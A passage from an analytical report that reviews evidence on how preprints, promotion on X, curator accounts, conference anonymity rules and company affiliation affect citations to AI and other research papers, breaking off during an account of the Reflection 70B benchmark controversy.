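*Effects of Research Paper Promotion via ArXiv and X* (Bagchi, Malmi and Grabowicz, 2025) is the largest of these studies. The researchers collected 501,766 physics papers but only 18,113 computer science papers. They used a tenth of the physics papers for their estimates because the full set needed too much computer memory. They counted citations over the five years after a paper first appeared anywhere, so papers posted early did not gain citations merely by being available for longer. Because their citation data ended in 2022, the newest papers date from 2017.

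The table shows how many extra citations they attributed to each kind of promotion, and how that number compares with the citation count of the average paper in the field.

| Promotion | Computer science | Share of average | Physics | Share of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting on arXiv before the conference or journal version | 21.1 ± 17.4 | 30% | 3.9 ± 1.1 | 20% |
| Revising the arXiv version | 18.4 ± 17.6 | 26% | 4.3 ± 0.9 | 22% |
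| A post on X by anyone | 44.4 ± 8.0 | 58% | 6.9 ± 3.5 | 29% |
| A post by an author, not only by others | 28.4 ± 11.2 | 32% | 0.8 ± 3.9 | 3% |

The 95% confidence interval for early posting in computer science runs from about 4 to 39 extra citations, while the interval for promotion on X runs from 36 to 52. The raw numbers exaggerate the difference between the fields, because the computer science papers averaged about 70 citations in five years and the physics papers about 19. Relative to these averages, the gain associated with a post on X is twice as large in computer science as in physics. This gain also kept growing for about four years in computer science but not in physics, which Bagchi and colleagues take as a sign that word of mouth matters more in computer science.

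### How they estimated the effects

Promoted papers differ from other papers even before anyone promotes them, so Bagchi and colleagues adjusted for each paper's venue, subfield, date and number of authors, and for the citation counts and h-indices of its first author and its most cited author. They used doubly robust estimation, which combines two statistical models. One predicts a paper's citations from these characteristics and from whether anyone promoted it. The other predicts how likely someone was to promote a paper with these characteristics, which makes it possible to give extra weight to informative cases, such as a promoted paper by unknown authors. If either model is correct, the estimated average effect of promotion is correct too. But neither model can adjust for unmeasured characteristics, such as how exciting the idea is.

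The estimate for X has a more specific problem. Given one paper that people had posted about and one that they hadn't, the second model correctly identified which was which 97% of the time, which means that the two groups have very few comparable papers. This is probably because the characteristics for this estimate included the total number of followers of everyone who had posted about the paper, which is zero for every paper that nobody posted about. The analysis therefore has to use quite different papers to estimate how promoted papers would have done without promotion. The true uncertainty is probably much greater than ± 8.

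The result for revisions is another reason for caution. Uploading a new version brings little publicity, yet it is associated with almost as many extra citations as early posting. Revision may well improve a paper, but authors also keep working on papers they think are important, as Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge. If importance explains part of the result for revisions, it may have inflated the other results too. Similarly, arXiv papers in astrophysics seemed to have a citation advantage until researchers accounted for the extra time online and authors' tendency to post their better work.

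An earlier study, *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (Feldman, Lo and Ammar, 2018), found a larger difference. Computer science papers posted before acceptance received 65% more citations in the following year than papers posted afterwards, though Feldman and colleagues said the finding was not causal. Early posting probably does bring some citations, so Elazar and colleagues probably subtracted too much when they used citations to correct for quality.

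Bagchi and colleagues found that papers people had posted about on X had a 68% advantage in citations where the later paper draws heavily on the earlier one, which the search engine Semantic Scholar identifies using machine learning. This was slightly larger than their advantage in citations overall, so the advantage was not limited to passing mentions. Either publicity leads people to build on a paper, or people post about papers that are worth building on.

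### AK and Aran Komatsuzaki

Bagchi and colleagues treated any post on X as promotion, regardless of the account's audience size. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied curator accounts specifically in *Position: AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*. They looked for people with a large audience who regularly shared new arXiv preprints and did not mainly promote themselves. Only two met the conditions, AK (@_akhaliq) and Aran Komatsuzaki. Between December 2018 and October 2023, AK shared 9,171 papers and Komatsuzaki 1,273. AK also shared about two-thirds of the papers Komatsuzaki shared. Half of the papers had been on arXiv for less than a day when they were shared.

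The researchers then looked for a matched control for each paper from the same venue and year. The control also had to fall into the same broad bands for number of authors and for the h-indices and citation counts of the first author and the most prominent author. Among the papers that qualified, they chose the one closest in topic. They measured closeness with a language model that converts a title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that papers on similar subjects get similar lists. They found matches for 6,890 of AK's papers and 955 of Komatsuzaki's.

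Papers shared by AK had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their controls. Those shared by Komatsuzaki had a median of 31, compared with 12 for their controls. The ratios are 1.7 and 2.6, although the paper's abstract describes the medians as two to three times higher.

Weissburg and colleagues compared conference review scores to check whether the curators had picked better papers, and found no significant difference between shared papers and controls. However, scores were available for both papers in only 939 of 7,222 pairs (13%). Review scores are also only a rough guide to how many people will cite a paper, because reviewers mostly judge whether the work is sound and new, and a sound paper may interest very few people.

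Individual pairs show how much the matching could miss. One shared paper described Singularity, Microsoft's worldwide system for scheduling AI workloads, and its control described Edge Impulse, a platform for running machine learning on very small devices. Both are about infrastructure for machine learning, but far more people will have wanted to know how Microsoft runs its data centres. The researchers could not match on institution because their data on authors' affiliations were too patchy, so some of the gap they found may come from the names of companies and universities rather than from the curators.

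The authors who appeared most often were already well known. AK shared 85 papers by Sergey Levine, 82 by Furu Wei, 71 by Jianfeng Gao, 64 by Luke Zettlemoyer and 62 by Ziwei Liu. Komatsuzaki most often shared papers by Zettlemoyer (31), Quoc V. Le (28) and Yi Tay (26). These are small shares of the total (Levine was on fewer than 1% of AK's papers), and such prolific authors would come up often even if a curator picked papers at random, so these counts aren't evidence that either curator favours famous people. Still, any citations the posts bring go partly to people who already have many.

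### The negative outcome control

Weissburg and colleagues tried to remove the remaining differences in quality with a negative outcome control, the method Elazar and colleagues had applied to acceptance. Elazar and colleagues had used citations as a stand-in for the papers' hidden qualities. Weissburg and colleagues wanted to explain citations, so they used review scores instead, assuming that the curators' posts could not affect the scores.

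Let Y be the percentage of papers that are highly cited and N the percentage that are highly rated by reviewers, with a subscript 1 for shared papers and 0 for controls. The estimated effect of sharing is

effect = (Y₁ − N₁) − (Y₀ − N₀)

In an invented example, 60% of shared papers and 41% of controls are highly cited, while 52% of shared papers and 50% of controls are highly rated. Shared papers therefore lead by 19 percentage points on citations and 2 on ratings. Under this method, 2 of the 19 points count as a difference in quality and the other 17 as the effect of sharing.

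In the real data, before this correction, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely than controls to be in the top half for citations, 16 points more likely to be in the top quarter and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The corrected estimates were smaller but all statistically significant. Weissburg and colleagues concluded that sharing helps less at the very top, but in relative terms it seems to help more there. With an average of 10%, a gap of 9 points means that about 14.5% of shared papers reached the top tenth, compared with 5.5% of controls, a ratio of more than two and a half. For the top half, the ratio is only about one and a half.

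The subtraction is accurate only if the hidden qualities affect citations and ratings by the same amount, which hype is unlikely to do. Suppose the shared papers in the invented example had striking demonstrations that would have made them 12 points more likely to be highly cited even if no curator had mentioned them, but only 2 points more likely to be highly rated. The method would subtract 2 points and give an estimate of 17, when the true effect was 7. The method could also underestimate the effect. If reviewers saw a curator's post and scored the paper higher because of it, the method would subtract part of the effect it is meant to measure.

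### What happens when chance picks the papers

A randomised trial avoids these problems, because papers chosen at random for promotion will on average be no better or more exciting than the rest. *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful such trial. Its 11 authors were life scientists who had about 15,000 Twitter followers each on average at the start and 20,000 by the end. Each took a journal in their field. Once a month, for ten months, a coordinator drew five of the journal's new articles at random and asked the scientist to tweet about one of them in their usual style and ignore the other four. Their followers did not know about the experiment.

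The tweets increased downloads. In the five journals with download figures, people downloaded the tweeted articles 3.9 times as often as the others on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as often the day after. Three years later, the 110 tweeted articles averaged 13.4 citations on Google Scholar and the 440 others averaged 12.0. In Web of Science, another database, the averages were 8.6 and 8.0. Neither difference was statistically significant.

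Branch and colleagues concluded that scientists should not expect tweeting to bring them detectably more citations. That is fair, but the effect may not be zero. They saw a 12% gain on Google Scholar and calculated that they would have needed at least 330 tweeted articles to confirm a gain that small. Going by the p-value for that comparison, their data are consistent with anything from a loss of about a tenth to a gain of about a third. Bagchi and colleagues estimated gains of 29% for physics, which is just within that range, and 58% for computer science, which is well above it.

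Researchers have run several similar trials in medicine.

| Field | Articles promoted and not promoted | Promotion | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 65 and 65 | The journal's blog, Facebook page and Twitter account, which had few followers | 4.1 and 3.7 after two years (not significant) |
| Cardiology | 694 in total, half of them promoted | Twitter promotion and 24 hours of free access | 12% more for promoted articles (disputed) |
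| Thoracic surgery | 56 and 56 | Tweets from 13 accounts with about 53,000 followers in total | Increases of 3.1 and 0.7 after one year (disputed) |
| Headache medicine | 24 and 24 | Press releases, graphics, videos and several social networks | 11% to 19% more after two years, depending on the database |
| Neurosurgery | 89 and 88 | One tweet from the publisher's account | 12.8 and 16.5 after four and a half years (not significant) |

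The neurosurgery figures come from *Does social media promotion influence citation counts?* (Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues, 2025), which followed its articles for longer than any of the others. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, a trial with 162 articles, also found no significant difference, but the median article in each group had only one citation after about a year. With so few citations, a trial of that size could hardly have detected a moderate effect.

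People quote the thoracic surgery trial more often than any other as evidence that tweeting increases citations. Luc, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *Does Tweeting Improve Citations?*, reported that tweeted articles gained more than four times as many citations in a year as the others. Phil Davis (2020), in *Reanalysis of Tweeting Study Yields No Citation Benefit*, reconstructed the list of articles from an appendix to an earlier paper and looked up their citations. After about 2.4 years, the tweeted articles averaged 5.5 citations and the others 4.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The list also included 16 editorials and 3 reviews, although the trial was supposed to cover only original research.

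Citations accumulate, so a lead of 2.4 after one year should not shrink to 0.6 later unless the two counts came from different sources. Luc and colleagues replied in a letter to the journal that they stood by their data, but their result is weak evidence until somebody explains the discrepancy. The cardiology result is also doubtful. Free access may have helped the promoted articles, and Davis pointed out in a separate critique that the gain was no longer significant after allowing for how unevenly citations are spread. Together, the trials suggest that in medicine and the life sciences a tweet or two adds few citations, while a heavy campaign might add 10% or 20%.

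### Why AI may be different

The average tweet in the experiment by Branch and colleagues appeared on screens about 3,000 times and led to 18 clicks on the article, too few to produce 44 citations. The AI curators have far larger audiences, and Weissburg and colleagues note that earlier research had not covered accounts of that size.

It also matters who the followers are. Branch and colleagues report that scientists with more than 10,000 followers typically have as many followers among the general public as among scientists, and members of the public rarely write papers. But many people follow AK or Komatsuzaki to find new AI papers, and some of them are writing their own papers that month. If citations build on each other as they do in Price's urn model, a few extra readers matter most on a preprint's first day.

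These are good reasons to expect a larger effect in AI, but the curators also choose what to share. In the trials, papers were picked at random, whereas AK and Komatsuzaki pick from hundreds of new preprints and presumably look for ones that people will like. An experienced curator's choices would get more citations than average even if nobody read the account. Matching by venue, topic and author cannot remove that advantage, because it doesn't account for the figures, the demonstration and the company's name, all of which the curator has seen.

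Sharing on X therefore likely does increase citations to AI papers, but the increase is probably much smaller than the gap between 24 citations and 14. A curator could measure it by drawing up a shortlist each day and posting a random half of it. Weissburg and colleagues list the lack of a randomised trial among their study's limitations.

### Has the audience left X?

Almost all of this evidence comes from Twitter before or shortly after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. Branch and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of nearly 9,200 scientists who had been active there. Of these, 54% had cut back or left within the previous six months, and 46% had opened an account on another network. *Timing and cross-platform presence shape the online dissemination of science* (2025) describes the discussion of research as spread across news sites, blogs and social media. Both sources cover science in general. There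 are also signs that the audience on X has remained, since the account in the neurosurgery trial gained 30% more followers between July 2023 and May 2025, though follower counts include people who no longer log in.

There is much less evidence about AI researchers. By 2023, the two curators were linking to papers on Hugging Face, a website for AI models that also has pages for new papers, as well as on arXiv. Some curation may have moved to Hugging Face. But people still have to read X to see the curators' links there, and these studies don't show how many AI researchers now find papers elsewhere. The estimates for the two curators apply only to 2018 to 2023.

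### Should authors stay quiet during review?

A rule that delays publicity may reduce a paper's citations, but without such a rule, reviewers may learn who wrote the paper. Conferences have tried several compromises.

ACL's anonymity period ran from one month before the submission deadline until authors received a decision, but preprints posted before it began were allowed. Critics argued that the rule hurt early-career researchers most. A student looking for a job may have only one or two papers to show, and could not publicise them for months while somebody else's similar work appeared online. Waiting mattered less to a professor with twenty other papers. The exemption for earlier preprints also favoured well-staffed groups, which were more likely to finish a month ahead of the deadline.

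Supporters of the rule replied that anonymity protects people whose names or institutions count against them. ACL sided with the critics and dropped the rule in 2024.

*The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026) found that the share of papers at ACL's venues with a preprint online during review rose from 20% in 2023 to 48% in 2025. Authors at the 50 institutions with the most publications made more use of the new freedom. Their rate of early posting rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 52% in 2025, compared with a rise from 7.9% to 36% among authors at institutions ranked below 250th. The study also found that reviewers gave higher scores to authors they recognised, but only when those authors came from the top 50 institutions.

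They also surveyed 75 researchers in language technology and interviewed 14. Of those surveyed, 76% agreed that public preprints benefit authors at well-resourced institutions more. Half of those outside the top 50 institutions said other people's preprints overshadowed their own work, compared with 29% of those inside. In countries that publish little in the field, 58% did not promote their papers at all, compared with 10% in the countries that publish most. The 58% is only seven people out of twelve, but the interviews suggest reasons for it. One participant in West Africa described "a race for visibility" that people with a platform were already winning, and another in North Africa mentioned hostility and trolls.

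Pranav and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the anonymity period had not protected underrepresented researchers, and they recommend better reviewing, lower conference costs and mentoring instead. Their evidence is mostly participants' opinions, since their review data begin in late 2023 and cover very little of the period when the rule applied. Several participants did say that the rule had held back junior researchers or isolated people at poorer institutions, but nobody has measured whether early posting brings more citations or job offers to a student than to a professor. The critics' argument is plausible because students have fewer other ways to become known. The figures since 2024 show that leading institutions use the freedom to post early more than others do, but this is compatible with students gaining more from each preprint.

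The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) tried restricting publicity. Its *Reviewer Guidelines* for 2022 listed a social media ban among the year's major changes, with a silence period from 19 October 2021, four weeks before the submission deadline, to 2 March 2022. Such a ban targets the posts most likely to reach reviewers. It also stops a student from announcing a paper, while a curator with no submission at stake has little reason to stay silent.

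Both organisations now allow much more. At ACL's venues, authors may post preprints under their own names and discuss them at any time. The submitted version must still be anonymous, and authors must declare any preprint when they submit. ACL warns them not to publicise the work too widely, because it wants to find qualified reviewers who don't know who wrote it. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to ACL's conferences, gives priority to their reviews.

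CVPR's 2026 guidelines allow authors to post a submission on arXiv, build a website for it, present the work in academic talks, and publicly describe the technology and why it matters. Authors may not say publicly that the paper is under submission to CVPR. They also may not discuss it with the media before acceptance, and the paper can be removed from the conference if they do.

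## Why papers from large AI companies are cited more

Papers from the largest AI companies receive far more citations than papers from leading universities, even though conferences apply their publicity rules to everyone who submits. The company's name may be one reason, but these companies also have more computing power, hire experienced researchers, and release models that other people use and cite.

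### The size of the gap

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from January 2020 to March 2025. Company papers had a mean of 78 citations, and university papers had a mean of 22.

| Institution | Papers, adjusted for authorship | Mean citations |
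|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 30 |
| Stanford | 828 | 24 |
| UC Berkeley | 421 | 23 |
| MIT | 607 | 20 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 19 |
| New York University | 411 | 17 |

The adjustment, called fractional authorship, divides each paper among institutions according to the share of its authors who work at each. Suppose a paper with 200 citations has ten authors, five from Google DeepMind, two from Stanford and three from elsewhere. Google DeepMind gets half a paper and 100 citations, and Stanford gets a fifth of a paper and 40 citations. Both shares equal 200 citations per paper, but the paper has more weight in Google DeepMind's mean than in Stanford's. Every author counts equally, even if one did most of the work and another gave only occasional advice.

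A few papers can change these means a lot. The data lack a citation count for OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which describes how to train a language model to follow instructions using human feedback. The paper, whose authors were all at OpenAI, had about 13,000 citations, roughly as many as the University of Washington's total. Including it would raise OpenAI's mean from 278 to more than 470.

The researchers also collected the two groups' papers differently. They found university papers by searching OpenAlex, a free database of research, for words such as "transformer" and "language model". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic and was missing some of OpenAI's, so they took those from the companies' websites. A company can choose what to put on its website, which may raise its average number of citations. But the researchers also counted the two companies' research blog posts as papers, and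 these probably get fewer citations. They did not collect papers from Meta's website, so Meta's figures are the least complete.

Strauss and colleagues also used a regression to estimate a paper's chance of being among the most cited 1%. It controlled for whether a paper was about safety and, if so, which of eight safety topics it covered. The chance was 2% or less for university papers and around 9% for company papers, so companies' choice of safety topics does not explain the gap. But the regression treated all papers on other subjects as one group and did not adjust for a paper's age, its authors' earlier success or the hardware they used. Age could matter because Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, so its papers have probably had longer to collect citations.

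The companies' lead is especially clear in research on safety and reliability, which accounts for 1,178 of the papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations in this area than any of the six universities, although only Google DeepMind has also written more papers. Most of the lead comes from testing and alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend). The study's definition of alignment includes making a model useful as well as harmless, so it covers methods that developers need for ordinary products. Universities get a much larger share of their citations from work on ethics and bias than the companies do.

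Companies' position among the most cited AI papers has weakened. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the 100 most cited AI publications from each year. Companies working without universities produced 17 of them in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only six in 2024. Universities produced the most papers on the list in every year. The report counts joint papers separately, which is how Google alone could have authors on seven of the 2024 papers. The ranking uses OpenAlex, so it may miss reports that companies publish only on their own websites.

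### Company money without the company's name

A company can also fund research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) sorted 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 by the funders listed in their acknowledgements. This method counts a university paper as industry-funded if its acknowledgements list a Google grant, but it may count a paper by Google employees as unfunded if no funder is listed.

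They report that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no funding. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is an h-index for papers from a five-year period, calculated here for each group instead of for one author.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index | h5-index as share of papers |
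|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 | 12% |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 | 4% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 | 2% |

The percentages are misleading, because "highly cited" means at least 570 citations in one group, 893 in another and 380 in the third. Larger groups also tend to get lower percentages, even when their papers are no worse. For example, four papers with 4, 3, 2 and 1 citations have an h-index of 2, which is 50% of the papers. Eight papers, two with each of those citation counts, have an h-index of 3, which is 37.5%.

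The medians are a fairer comparison. The typical industry-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the typical paper with other funding, which in turn had more than four times as many as the typical unfunded paper. Having any funding seems to matter a lot, perhaps because funders choose promising projects. But individual papers vary widely, and funding type explains less than 2% of the variation in citations. Gnewuch and Ruas put it at 13.3%, but the correlation they report is 0.133, which must be squared to give the share explained.

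They also introduced the Citation Preference Ratio, which compares the citations that a group receives with the number it would receive if every paper had an equal share:

Citation Preference Ratio = citations to the group / (all citations × the group's share of papers)

If 10% of papers have industry funding and AI papers make 1,000 citations in total, a proportional share for industry-funded papers would be 100 citations. If they receive 130, their ratio is 1.3. The ratio for industry-funded papers rose above 1 in 2021, but unfunded papers had a higher ratio until 2022. The ratio doesn't account for quality or topic, so a high one cannot show whether people prefer the funder or the work.

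Companies could also gain citations by citing one another. Gnewuch and Ruas call this insularity, and measure it by comparing the share of citations that industry-funded work receives from industry-funded papers with its average share across all three groups. They found a difference of about 2 percentage points, which would be the result if, for example, the share was 12% from industry-funded papers and 10% on average. They describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular, but the other two groups favoured papers like their own more strongly. A difference this small could explain only a little of the gap in citations.

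### Computing power

Researchers train AI models mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Companies have far more GPUs than universities do, which limits who can build the largest models. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) examined an existing list of notable language and vision models. Company teams had produced 25 of the models from 2022, and university teams had produced two. A model needed at least 1,000 citations to be on the list, so these counts cannot show that computing power brings citations, but they suggest that few universities could compete in building the largest models.

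Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied 5,889 conference papers on foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. The median paper used four GPUs, but a few very large projects raised the mean to 46.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three leading language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. For each paper that gave enough detail, they measured hardware capability by multiplying the number of GPUs in the largest set it reported by each GPU's theoretical top speed. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by this measure held 84% to 90% of the total capability but received only 27% to 32% of the citations. If hardware had nothing to do with citations, they would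 have received about 20%.

The researchers compared papers on the same topic from the same year and adjusted for venue, team size and the number of organisations involved. Papers with ten times the GPU capability ranked 3.52 percentile points higher in citations on average (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 5.77). A typical paper that used 80 GPUs instead of eight would move from the 50th percentile to between the 53rd and 54th. Adding hardware to the analysis explained only another 0.42% of the variation in citation rank. In a slightly smaller sample, the estimate was 3.13 points, and it fell to 2.74 when the researchers also adjusted for the authors' and institutions' earlier records.

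However, percentiles compress differences at the top, where papers a few places apart can differ by thousands of citations. When Chen and colleagues analysed citation counts directly, a tenfold increase in hardware capability was associated with 61% more citations on average. At that rate, hardware alone could explain the gap between means of 78 and 22 citations only if companies used about 450 times as much hardware per paper. That is conceivable for a leading laboratory's largest models but not for most company papers. This estimate is very rough because it applies a result from conference papers to a much wider range of work.

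The study is good evidence that hardware is not the main reason some papers at these three conferences are cited more than others. It is much weaker evidence about the most famous company models, because companies often describe those in technical reports, which the data leave out. The results also may not apply to research on images or robots. The study measures how much hardware a paper reported but not how long the authors used it, and only 38.5% of the papers reported both the type and number of GPUs.

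Even the reported GPU counts are often wrong. Hao and colleagues compared authors' survey answers with the published figures for 140 papers. In 46% of cases, the authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and in 15% they had used fewer. Errors like these usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. Hao and colleagues found that citations were only modestly related to the number of GPUs, but more strongly related to total computing speed. They did not separate the effect of hardware from that of an institution's reputation, and they found no significant difference between the hardware reported in company and university papers. Chen and colleagues, however, did find more hardware in papers with company authors.

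### Talent and team size

Liang and colleagues used AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 to examine whether company papers are cited more because companies have better researchers. Among papers from 2015, those by company-only teams were 74% more likely than those by university-only teams to be in the most cited tenth five years later. The same pattern appeared among teams with high, medium and low average h-indices.

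They then analysed 149,303 papers, controlling for one more set of characteristics at a time. The table gives the remaining lead over university-only teams, measured as a difference in the logarithm of citations after three years.

| What the analysis accounts for | Lead of company-only teams | Lead of joint teams |
|---|---|---|
| Type of team only | 0.263 | 0.488 |
| Also team size | 0.197 | 0.409 |
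| Also authors' h-index and years since first paper | 0.193 | 0.341 |
| Also field | 0.184 | 0.326 |

If these are natural logarithms, company-only teams had about 30% more citations before any adjustments and about 20% more after all of them. Most of the reduction came from adjusting for team size. A larger team can do more work and has more people to publicize the paper and cite it later. After that adjustment, accounting for the authors' past records barely changed the lead of company-only teams. Past records mattered more for joint teams, whose senior members had an average h-index of about 32, compared with 23 in the other two groups.

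This is evidence against the idea that companies lead mainly because they employ people with long publication records. Talent could still explain the lead, because a brilliant recent graduate has a low h-index and companies may be good at spotting such people before their citations accumulate. Adjusting for h-index can also remove part of the employer's own effect, since an employer's name may have helped attract some of the citations behind an author's h-index. The data end in 2020, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before Anthropic existed.

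### Whether companies choose more popular topics

A paper on a popular subject has more potential readers who might cite it. In Liang and colleagues' analysis, controlling for field reduced the lead of company-only teams only slightly, from 0.193 to 0.184. But the fields were broad, such as computer vision and robotics, and each includes both popular and neglected subjects. University teams were more likely to cite unusual combinations of earlier work, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign of novelty. Some university teams may be cited less because they work on problems that few others study.

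Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, made a much finer comparison by following individual phrases, which they call memes, meaning pieces of an idea passed on through citations. Their data covered 166,455 papers up to 2020, and they counted 17 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Tencent, as Big Tech.

For each phrase and each group of institutions, they measured how often papers that cite the group's work on a subject go on to use the phrase themselves:

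sticking factor = citing papers that use the phrase / all citing papers

Suppose 50 papers cite Big Tech papers whose abstracts mention "transfer learning", and 20 of the 50 use the phrase in their own abstracts. The sticking factor for Big Tech is 40%. If 300 papers cite university papers whose abstracts mention the phrase, and 90 of the 300 use it in their own, the figure for universities is 30%. In this invented example, the phrase spreads at a higher rate from Big Tech, although it spreads to more papers from universities.

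Giziński and colleagues compared the same phrases across groups and found higher sticking factors for those in Big Tech papers, so companies' choice of subjects is probably not the whole explanation. However, two papers that use the same phrase can differ greatly in quality, and one may come with a model that many people want to try. The method may also favour small groups. If only ten papers cite a group's work on a subject, the sticking factor is either zero or at least 10%. Leaving out the zeros, as the researchers did in a related comparison, therefore makes a small group look more influential.

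Giziński and colleagues' other results were less favourable to Big Tech. Across all phrases, its sticking factors were not significantly different from those of universities. Papers with authors from both Big Tech and universities had the most citations, largely because fewer of them had none (54%, compared with 61% for Big Tech alone and 65% for universities alone). Among papers with at least one citation, joint papers and Big Tech papers were indistinguishable, and both did better than university papers. The researchers conclude that it is an oversimplification to say Big Tech dominates AI research.

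### Models that other researchers use

Researchers who run experiments on another group's model normally cite the paper that introduced it. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and modify, were the most widely used in papers on foundation models. OpenAI's GPT models, which people can use only through the company, also appeared often. Software attracts citations in the same way. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of PyTorch, a programming library from Meta that much of the field uses to build models.

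Widely used models could explain why the gap in mean citations is so large. A university paper with a clever idea may be useful to a few dozen specialists, while thousands of people may need to cite a model they have used. Those citations credit a useful tool, and the model would probably have received most of them even if an unknown laboratory had released it on the same terms. The company's name may still help, though, because people have to hear of a model and trust it before they build on it.

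None of these studies measured how much of the companies' lead comes from such citations. Strauss and colleagues counted a citation for using a model the same as one for an idea. Chen and colleagues accounted for whether a paper released code or other materials, but only to check their result on hardware, which hardly changed. A better test would separate company papers that came with a widely used model from those that didn't, and compare each group with similar university papers. If the lead nearly disappeared for papers without such a model, the released models would be the likely cause.

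### Whether the name itself brings citations

A company's name probably helps its papers get cited. Reviewers at the WSDM conference gave better scores to papers from top companies when they could see who had written them, and companies can publicise their work in ways that students cannot. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that papers involving companies had more online attention and more citations. But people may talk about these papers because they are useful, in which case the company's name would matter little.

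Every study discussed here compares different papers, so none isolates the effect of a company's name on citations. The gap that remains after adjusting for hardware, field or past success may still reflect differences in quality and usefulness.

Some of the results suggest that a famous name is not enough to attract citations. Microsoft is far better known to the public than Anthropic, but its papers averaged 32 citations, compared with 131 for Anthropic's. Anthropic may be more prestigious among AI researchers, but the difference could as easily come from what the two companies publish, since Microsoft's research programme is much larger and more varied.

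Liang and colleagues also divided joint papers by who led them, based on the first author and the last, who is often the senior researcher. Papers were more likely to become highly cited when both came from companies than when both came from universities. This suggests that having a company's name somewhere in the author list does not fully explain the extra citations. The name may still matter if readers pay most attention to the first and last authors, and company-led projects may also have better access to the company's computers.

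Gnewuch and Ruas's data could support a closer test because they include authors' employers as well as funders. Researchers could compare company-funded papers by university authors with papers by the company's own staff, matching them on topic, hardware, team size and whether they released a model. Both groups would have company support, but only the staff papers would list the company as an affiliation. The comparison would still be imperfect, because companies do not choose whom to fund or hire at random. An experiment could provide stronger evidence by showing researchers the same paper with different affiliations and testing whether the affiliation affected how likely they were to read, use or cite it.

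## Announcements, demonstrations and leaderboards

A company can publish a blog post, a video or a table of test scores without outside approval and make a result widely known within hours, while citations to its papers take years to build up. Outsiders can start checking the claim only once it is public, and by then it may have reached millions of people.

### From a post to a funding round

An announcement usually leads with one claim that is easy to repeat, such as a test score, first place on a leaderboard or the solution of a famous problem. Employees and investors share the announcement from their own accounts, where journalists and the people who run curator accounts see it. A reporter on a deadline can quote the founder and reproduce a chart from the announcement, but can seldom test the model properly. The coverage brings users, and the company can cite both when it recruits staff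 or raises money.

Publicity for one model can attract money for computers and researchers, which can make the next model better. Similarly, the attention that a chair's name drew to Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) drafts may have improved them.

Companies also dominate news about AI more generally. In a 2018 study of six British news outlets over eight months, summarised in the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives. The institute's 2019 factsheet, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, put academics at around 17% of the sources in AI news.

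More recent coverage still relies heavily on business. Between 2018 and 2024, companies and other economic actors appeared in roughly 85% of articles about AI policy in eight leading newspapers from Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The British and American papers gave more space to academics, campaign groups and trade unions, mainly because they more often ran stories with several sources. Companies naturally appear in stories about their own products, but this becomes a problem when nobody else in the story can check their claims.

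### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, who ran a small AI writing assistant company called HyperWrite, announced on X that he had made "the world's top open-source model". He had trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further so that it would correct its own mistakes before answering. His chart showed the new model, Reflection 70B, ahead of Meta's models and competitive with the best commercial ones.

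VentureBeat's *Meet the new most powerful open source AI model in the world* (2024) reported the claim the same day and described the model as rigorously tested, though the scores came from Shumer. The reporter also tried the online demonstration, which suggested questions such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". The model answered correctly after more than a minute. By then so many people were visiting the site that Shumer's team was looking for more GPUs.

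Two days later Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, published its own result for Reflection on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. OODA Loop's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of 'fraud'* quotes the finding that Reflection scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B and significantly lower than Llama 3.1 70B. The extra training therefore seemed to have made Meta's model worse. Shumer blamed a faulty upload, but Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false* reports that Artificial Analysis could not match his scores on a private version either. Shumer apologised five days after the launch, writing "I got ahead of myself" in a post that IBM quotes.

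In October Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem with new scores. Shumer had a small investment in Glaive, which he revealed only after the launch.

| Test | What it covers | Score in September | Score in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 55.3% | 55.6% |
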